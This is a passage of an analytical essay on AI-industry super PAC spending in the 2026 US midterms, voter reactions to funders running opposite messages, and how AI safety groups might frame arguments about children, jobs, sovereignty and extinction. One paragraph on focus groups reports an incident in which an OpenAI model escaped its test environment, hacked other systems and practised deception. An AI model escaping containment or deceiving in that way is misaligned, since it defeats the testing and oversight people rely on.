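| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | None |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |

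Five of the six Democrats won, and eight of the nine Republicans lost. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result much better than which network paid for the advertisements. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost.

The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th District. Think Big spent about $260,000 on Moskowitz, the Democrat, and Defending Our Values spent about $857,000 on Singer, the Republican. Moskowitz won by 5 points. A Democrat there who wanted strict AI rules may have voted for the candidate backed by the network that opposed such rules, though she might well have done so anyway.

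Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered. This is slightly too strong, because Sataua counts Moskowitz's race among the most competitive. The network's largest loss was in South Carolina, where it and an allied group that favours data centres spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%.

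Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee who opposes AI regulation.

### Why the results cannot show a penalty

Democrats had a very good year in 2026, so these results alone don't show that voters punished the networks for running opposite advertisements. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, according to Gage, and *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) lists seven Senate seats that they took, including South Carolina's. Many Republicans lost without any AI company's involvement. The same national swing would also have made Public First's support for Democrats look effective.

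The networks also chose where to spend, which makes their success rates nearly meaningless. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92%. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so its wins there are no evidence that voters tolerated its methods.

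Most importantly, few voters probably knew who had paid for the advertisements. Suppose 5% of a candidate's voters learned that his sponsor had also paid for advertisements with the opposite message, and each became 10 percentage points less likely to vote for him. He would lose half a percent of his votes. The penalty among the voters who knew could be large, but the total loss would be too small to detect in the results of an election with such a large swing.

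Voters were most likely to have heard about Graham's AI money, because Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may well have hurt her, since voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots held the same day. But Andrews was attacking Graham's link to an unpopular industry, not the network's habit of giving Democrats a different message. An honest advertisement about data centres would have left Graham open to the same attack.

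Comparing races with and without AI money wouldn't solve the problem either, because voters heard attacks on the industry in many places. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes an analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but this doesn't show whether they knew or cared who had paid for the advertisements.

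### Groups that attacked AI money openly

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded partly by AI industry employees and teachers' unions, wanted voters to know where the money came from. It told reporters that it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". In October, it announced that it would spend $1.2 million against Flint, Feely and Gomez, all of whom Leading the Future had backed. It opposed all three, two Republicans and a Democrat, for the same reason, so a voter who learned about its work in another district would have found it consistent.

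Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, also campaigned on AI itself. It planned to spend $4 million on advertisements attacking four House Republicans for voting to block state AI laws. Gold (2026) reports in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that the group spent another $2.5 million against Senators Jon Husted and Roger Marshall.

Gage writes that all 11 candidates the two groups targeted lost. This counts Husted twice because both groups targeted him, so ten people lost, nine of them Republicans. A single national swing could have defeated all nine Republicans, so the ten losses are not independent evidence. Gage also warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that of the swing.

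Gomez is the exception, because a swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain why a Democrat lost. His opponent was a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres. Voters in his Los Angeles district may have disliked his AI backers or wanted someone further to the left, and we can't tell which from one race.

Polls that Tomorrow Together commissioned in the four House districts gave its strategy some support. Voters trusted Democrats over Republicans by 7 to 10 points to hold AI executives accountable, and majorities in all four districts said that candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote. But a group that plans to run advertisements about AI has an interest in publishing polls like these. Democrats were also generally popular that autumn, so their lead on AI may have had little to do with AI.

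### When voters learn who paid

Pollsters and researchers can tell people directly about a candidate's backers, which rarely happens in elections. In a Politico poll from May, described in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), people choosing between hypothetical candidates were much less likely to pick one whose backers wanted looser rules for AI. This suggests Leading the Future was right to expect trouble if it talked about its aims. But the pollsters told people what the backers wanted, so some may have objected only to the policy and would have accepted the same money from a group they agreed with.

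Dudley and Neff (2025) tested reactions to the money itself, using descriptions of fictional candidates. Candidates who refused money from political action committees seemed more ethical and more likely to put voters ahead of special interests. But while candidates can refuse donations, they can't stop a super PAC from running advertisements, so voters may blame McAdams less for support he never asked for.

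Viewers of a real advertisement normally learn only the name of the committee that paid for it, and the names "American Mission" and "Jobs and Democracy" don't suggest artificial intelligence. *Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie, 2020) cites research suggesting that well-chosen names can make voters think a group is knowledgeable or trustworthy when it isn't. If so, disclosing the committee's name could make an advertisement more persuasive.

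A committee's name can affect opinion. Techdirt's *Don’t Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026), written by the researchers Brian Sheppard and Andrew Moshirnia, describes an experiment in which more than 650 people judged four proposed laws before and after learning the name of the committee behind each one. Some names fitted the politics of the law and others did not. According to Ground News' *Don’t trust the name on the PAC*, deceptive names could sharply reduce support even when people could read the proposal. The AI networks' names are less deceptive than the worst examples, such as "Lead Left", a committee with apparent Republican links that attacked Democrats as though from the left. Jobs and Democracy did support Democrats, but its name did not indicate why.

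Public records are incomplete as well. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that a campaign finance watchdog complained to federal regulators in May. The complaint said Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies, which the watchdog alleges hides who makes the advertisements. The arrangement doesn't hide the donors, so it wouldn't have stopped Koltai from connecting McAdams's advertisement with Gober's.

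Posts by influencers can be harder to trace than either. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 people on X who were probably paid to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Most of the posts had no sign of sponsorship, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

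None of these studies tested how voters react when told that one funder paid for opposite messages, and earlier experiments support conflicting predictions. Carrella and colleagues found that a warning about targeting did not remove the advantage of a targeted advertisement. But officials' explanations stopped working once someone suggested a hidden motive, and opposite advertisements from one funder suggest one fairly strongly.

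A fairly simple experiment could measure the reaction. Researchers would show Democrats the advertisement for McAdams and randomly divide them into three groups. The first would learn nothing about its funding, the second would learn that AI investors had paid for it, and the third would also learn that the same investors had paid to promote a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Comparing the first two groups would show how much learning about the AI money hurts McAdams, and comparing the second and third would show how much the opposite message adds to that harm. Asking everyone to rate both McAdams and Think Big would show which of them voters blame.

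## What the findings predict for AI safety groups

Think Big wanted voters to elect particular candidates. An AI safety group usually wants people to support a law, and it still has to deal with legislators after the election. The experiments on candidates are therefore a better guide to some of its choices than to others.

### What carries over from candidates

The results on tailored arguments apply best to AI safety groups, because those experiments mostly measured support for policies. If tailoring adds about half a point to support for other policies, it probably adds about as much to support for licensing AI.

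The experiments on promises and changes of position mostly measured support for a person or party. Voters can lose respect for a candidate and still vote for him because they dislike the other party more. An advocacy group doesn't have that protection, and its supporters lose nothing if they stop signing its petitions, so losing their respect could hurt it more than it would hurt a candidate.

On the other hand, nobody opposes the group from the start because of its party. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. This may not last, since Curi notes that Americans used to be unsure which party to trust on AI, but Democrats had a clear lead in the polls in four swing districts.

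Most voters will never compare two leaflets from the same group, but journalists and legislators' staff might, and the group needs them to believe its briefings. If 90% of them see a version meant for somebody else, an average loss of only 0.05 points among those readers cancels the average gain of 0.43 from personalisation among the other 10%. None of the experiments described so far measured how journalists or legislators react to such messages, so the size of their loss is unknown.

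There is some evidence about organisations. Messages that tied Black Lives Matter to particular subgroups made other natural supporters less willing to take part, which resembles a non-target penalty. Tailored charity appeals had small and inconsistent effects. These results give little reason to think that groups avoid the reactions candidates face, but we can't use them to estimate how large the penalties would be.

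### Children

In March 2026, a coalition including the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance began campaigning for tougher AI rules. It planned to spend at least eight figures that year, partly on advertisements featuring "parents, creators and workers", according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).

People without children probably won't punish an AI safety group for promising to protect children. British voters rewarded promises to groups they considered deserving, including groups they did not belong to, and most people presumably consider children deserving. The promise to young people did badly, but it was about young adults, not children.

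*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents repeatedly picked the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. People without children ranked the children theme second, and people over 65 with adult children were among those who liked it most. But this method only ranks messages against each other, so a message could come second and still make some people like the group less than if they had read nothing.

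In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) randomly assigned almost 6,200 Americans to consider a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI, and asked whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting a law to make AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties and appealed to both Trump and Harris voters. However, people aren't very good at predicting what would change their vote. The publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, also belongs to the conservative coalition, and the survey tested a law rather than a promise to put children first.

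Still, this is the safest prediction about any of the four arguments. It would be wrong if people without children rated a group clearly lower after it promised to put children first than after it promised nothing. A rating slightly lower than for a promise to protect everyone would not refute it, because people in Britain who were outside the targeted groups also rated promises to those groups slightly lower than promises to everyone.

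### Jobs

Guardrails Alliance, which campaigned against candidates backed by AI money, also argues for workers' rights, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). A group that talks about jobs can set workers against companies or present its policy as good for everyone.

People who don't see themselves as workers will probably accept either version, because promises to the working class barely reduced candidates' support among other people in Denmark, Britain and the United States. But the version that promises to benefit everyone should do better among professionals who gain from AI. German city residents, who were also on the winning side of a divide, disliked antagonistic messages and liked those that promised a common benefit.

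American polls suggest that siding with workers is popular. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 58% of people wanted the government to prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives for companies to keep innovating and beat the rest of the world. Among Trump voters, the figures were 50% and 24%. But the first option also included new jobs and health care, so we can't tell how many people simply wanted to take the workers' side.

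Worry about jobs also extends well beyond the people most at risk. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found no link between occupation and support for regulating AI. In Blue Rose's polling, 79% were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer jobs, while 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. Yet only 52% were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason, which includes AI, so mentioning AI probably led respondents to report more worry.

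A populist message about jobs could make AI safety look like a Democratic cause. Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist ones about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One of these populist videos said that the other side's politicians "work for the bots". A group that needs Republican votes in Congress may not want to increase support for Democrats. But Republicans can use similar language. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 44% agreed with a quotation from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, shown without his name, that described AI as working against "the working man".

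Jobs were the most compelling theme in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, but people in their focus groups rarely saw their own job as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain. An AI safety group may therefore find that people agree with its message about jobs but take no action.

The prediction that outsiders will tolerate a promise to workers is fairly secure. It would be refuted if managers and professionals rated the group clearly lower when it made the promise than when it made none. The advantage of the common-benefit version is less certain, because the German messages also differed in the policies they proposed. It would count against this advantage if professionals in an experiment responded as well to the group blaming AI companies as to the common-benefit version, with the same problem and proposed law in both.

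### Sovereignty

In July 2026, Public First Action planned advertisements for a dozen Republicans who had backed bills to tighten American control over semiconductors and other sensitive technology. Arguments for such control are aimed mainly at conservatives, which leaves liberals and people in other countries outside the intended audience.

American liberals will probably like the argument less than conservatives do, but they probably won't turn against the group. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found the widest gap between the parties on AI export controls, but 61% of Democrats still supported them, compared with 72% of Republicans. More Democrats (55%) than Republicans (49%) supported coordinating standards with allies.

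People in other countries may react worse to talk of national control. Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents to choose between proposals that differed in whether AI rules would be national or international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. An American group can therefore talk about national control without losing much support at home, but a British partner that repeated the message might lose support.

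"Sovereignty" can also mean staying ahead of China, which is harder to combine with strict rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. In the focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. So a group that assumes conservatives will only listen to arguments for national control may be underestimating them.

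The prediction about American liberals rests on the experiments on candidates, in which proximity was important. It is only moderately secure, because the poll measured support for export controls, not for a group that campaigns on them. It would be wrong if Democrats who were told that licences would keep advanced AI out of China's hands favoured licences less than Democrats who were given no reason.

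### Extinction

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development would be safe, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

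An AI safety group's warning about human extinction concerns everyone, so nobody has reason to resent being left out. The outsiders are instead people who find the warning implausible, and they may stop believing what the group says about other subjects.

Critics also argue that such warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, read about AI's benefits, or read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in content but not in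 style.

The news about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not make them think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm. If anything, they thought it slightly more capable, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 could be due to chance. Whatever they had read, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

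The only sign of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who read about existential risk rated how much immediate harms would matter if they happened 0.42 points lower out of 10. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance. The result in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke.

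The prediction that extinction warnings won't reduce the public's concern about present harms is the best tested in this section. If a large new experiment replicated a fall in that concern, it would refute the prediction. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the warnings could still affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. For example, a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings, even though voters can worry about two problems at once.

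The experiments also can't show how a warning affects a group's credibility, because participants read news items, not appeals from a group. Polls suggest that many people find human extinction from AI plausible but don't treat it as urgent. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

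Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier research, 59% of people had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. The most common objection, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. People can hold this view without thinking that the group is dishonest or foolish.

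The loss of credibility may be greater among the educated people whom a group most needs to convince. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. The Harvard figure is old, and students aren't journalists or legislators, so this is only weak evidence.

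The evidence a group offers seems to matter a good deal. Engagious ran its focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the warning as scaremongering.

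Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement. A large experiment could easily compare the two kinds of evidence. It could also test the prediction about credibility by asking sceptics whether they believed the same group's claims about children. If they believed these claims just as much after reading an extinction warning, the prediction would be wrong.

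### Which arguments conflict

A group can use all four arguments to support one licensing law, but it can also use some pairs of them to support incompatible positions. For each pair, the table gives one policy that fits both arguments and an example of a conflict if there is an obvious one.

| Arguments | One policy that fits both | Positions that conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children and jobs | Companies are liable for harm to children and must report layoffs caused by AI | No obvious example |
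| Children and sovereignty | Companies must test chatbots for child safety, and the government controls chip exports | Parents hear that chatbots need strict rules, conservatives that any rule would help China |
| Children and extinction | A licence requires tests for both dangers | No obvious example |
| Jobs and sovereignty | The government controls chip exports and pays for retraining | Workers hear that automation will slow down, conservatives that America will automate first |
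| Jobs and extinction | A licence requires safety tests and a plan for displaced workers | Workers hear that no law will put jobs at risk, others that all AI development must stop at once |
| Sovereignty and extinction | The government tests powerful models and controls chip exports | Conservatives hear that America will keep its lead, others that a treaty will end the race |

The last pair causes the most trouble. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty and acknowledges that it would give up America's technological lead. A group that supported this treaty while telling conservatives that it wanted the United States to stay ahead would be misleading one audience or the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's interest. On that argument, a group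 could honestly tell conservatives that a treaty would protect the United States, as long as it did not also promise that the United States would win the race.

Protecting jobs and preventing extinction could also conflict. One commenter on *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that stopping AI development completely would now cause a recession. If so, a group that had promised to protect jobs would have to tell workers that a complete stop would cause a recession.

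Even compatible arguments can leave people with a false idea of a group's priorities. An age limit on chatbots would please many parents but do nothing to reduce the risk of human extinction. If a group's leaders would willingly give up the age limit to get stricter testing of powerful models, parents who joined because of their children might feel used.

### Public First Action's conservative project

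On 17 July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The project began with more than $7 million in advertising for Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Axios reports that the money would also pay for polling conservatives and for advertisements supporting members of Congress who had kept a block on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill.

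The project is clearly targeted, but the group did not hide the audience or the reasons. Less than three weeks earlier, its co-founder Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, had said in one sentence of a press release that protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China were not partisan issues (quoted in Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). A Democrat who came across the argument about China would find only what the group had already said publicly.

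The project should therefore cause little backlash over the reasons it gives. Its choice of politicians is riskier. When he announced the project, Stewart said AI companies had portrayed any guardrail as an attack on innovation, and added, "Republicans know better." That is a group appeal to Republicans, and many Democrats would probably dislike it. They might dislike money for Hawley or Cotton even more, whatever those senators think about AI. But the group had given its Democratic super PAC nearly $10 million in the previous quarter, so it could show that it helps Democrats too.

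Surprise could help the project among Republicans. Right-wing candidates in Denmark and the United States gained more than left-wing ones from promising to help the working class, possibly because voters didn't expect it from them. A Republican who wants to regulate AI companies might seem sincere for the same reason. Others on the right also want regulation. In May, more than 60 allies of Trump, including Steve Bannon, urged the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

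Donalds is an awkward choice for a safety group because, WYSU reports, Leading the Future had also funded a group supporting his campaign for governor of Florida. Either one of the networks misjudged him or both had reasons to support him that did not depend on his AI policy. In either case, voters could not infer from a safety group's support what he would do about AI.

Stewart's other job, chairing the AI team at the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, could also create a conflict. The institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) lists ensuring that the United States leads the world in AI innovation among the team's aims. That aim is compatible with Public First Action's demands for safety rules, transparency and oversight, but Stewart would have difficulty speaking for a group that wanted a treaty giving up the US lead.

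The advertisements may be the weakest part of the plan. In February, Public First Action told Axios that it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic (*Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, 2026). But many of its network's midterm advertisements did not mention AI. An advertisement that praises a senator for something else may help him win, but it can't persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards.

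### What "guardrails" means

Stewart talks about guardrails, the conservative coalition complains in its launch video that there are "no guardrails on AI", and Guardrails Alliance has the word in its name. They could each mean different laws by it.

The AI Policy Institute's poll used "guardrails" to mean different things in different questions. In one question, companies would have to adopt safety and security measures, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Respondents preferred this to no regulation by 78% to 8%. In a question about local data centres, the guardrails also covered transparency and job protections such as retraining. Respondents preferred a data centre with these guardrails to one without AI rules by 73% to 6%, but preferred it to no data centre by only 47% to 38%. An advocate who says that voters want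 guardrails could mean either set of rules.

In Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment, vagueness did little harm against an opponent on the other side of an issue but hurt against a rival with a precise version of the same policy. A vague call for "guardrails" should therefore work well enough against an opponent who wants no rules at all, but few opponents say they want that. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) quotes the leaders of Leading the Future, who say they want a national framework that creates jobs and protects "users, families, and communities". If a safety group is equally vague, voters will find it hard to tell the two apart.

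Vagueness will probably also hurt AI safety groups more as people come to care about AI, since Dutch voters tolerated vague candidates mainly on issues they cared little about. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose's polling, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

A precise demand can be popular. Engagious found that conservatives were more receptive to specific rules, such as requiring companies to report incidents, than to "more regulation" in general. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, although people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. When the institute asked whether people supported or opposed a formal review before release, which is closer to a licence, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it.

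None of these surveys randomly assigned some people to read the word "guardrails" and others to read a specific law proposed by the same group. If one did, and the vague version got more support among people who cared a lot about AI, the prediction would be wrong.

### Say the main worry, or start with the audience's?

Many people in AI safety worry most about extinction or permanent loss of human control. They disagree about whether to say so to everyone.

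Trippenbach and colleagues make the best case for starting with what each audience already cares about. Existential risk was the least compelling theme in their test and ranked last or second to last among most groups of respondents. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after prominent warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 along with news of the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot.

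They also argue that laws passed in response to familiar harms can reduce unfamiliar ones. A suicide might lead legislators to require safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help with catastrophic risks. Without public pressure, legislators may pass nothing. They acknowledge that legislators could stop at age limits or parental controls, and that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

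Separate organisations can also make the same demand, each for its own sincere reason. In April 2026, parents' groups, child-safety groups, environmentalists and AI safety groups jointly called on members of Congress to disavow support from AI super PACs, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026).

The best case for telling everyone the main worry starts with the small benefit of tailoring. If a personalised message adds only about half a point, a group can use one good message for everyone and lose almost nothing. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction won't make people care less about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that worries about AI usually reinforce each other.

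Being open about its aims also protects a group from being exposed. If an opponent reveals that a children's campaign is really about extinction, the group's explanations may stop working, as politicians' explanations did once someone suggested an ulterior motive. Legislators may also write a better law if they know what it is for. If they think the problem is chatbots for teenagers, they might exempt a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

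*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* reports that candour worked on the street. Its author, campaigning for Alex Bores in New York, told voters that humanity could lose control of AI, and about 90% stayed for the whole conversation. But these voters had already stopped to talk, many were probably university graduates, and they were not asked to agree that extinction was a bigger worry than unemployment. One commenter suspected that voters took "loss of control" to mean that big companies would control AI.

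The focus groups suggest that an AI safety group can begin with familiar worries and still be candid. Engagious's August script moved from jobs, children and privacy to the Hugging Face incident, then to catastrophe, then to specific laws. It worked with both liberals and conservatives. But in July, participants had supported the laws whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a safety group may not need the extinction argument to win support for these laws, though it might for a stricter one.

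The choice depends on what candour costs and on how likely people are to find out. Let c be the support a group loses by mentioning its main worry, h the support it loses if an audience later discovers that it left the worry out, and q the chance of that discovery. Candour gains more support when

q > c / h

If mentioning extinction lowers support by 2 points and being found out for leaving it out lowers support by 10, a group loses less by mentioning it when the chance of being found out is above 20%. A legislator's aide who looks up the group will almost certainly find out, so the group should tell her directly unless mentioning extinction would lose more support than being found out. Someone who glances at a leaflet about chatbots may never learn more, so leaving extinction out could win more support. A group may still think it owes people its real reason even when they are unlikely to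 discover it.

The existing message tests can't be used to fill in the formula because they did not measure c or h. An experiment with three versions of an appeal could measure both. The first version would argue for licences to protect children. The second would add that the group worries most about extinction. The third would follow the first appeal with a news report revealing the group's main worry. The difference in ratings between the first and second versions would be c, and the difference between the first and third would be h. Researchers should test legislative staff and journalists as well as the public, since staff and journalists are the most likely to find out what the group's main worry is.
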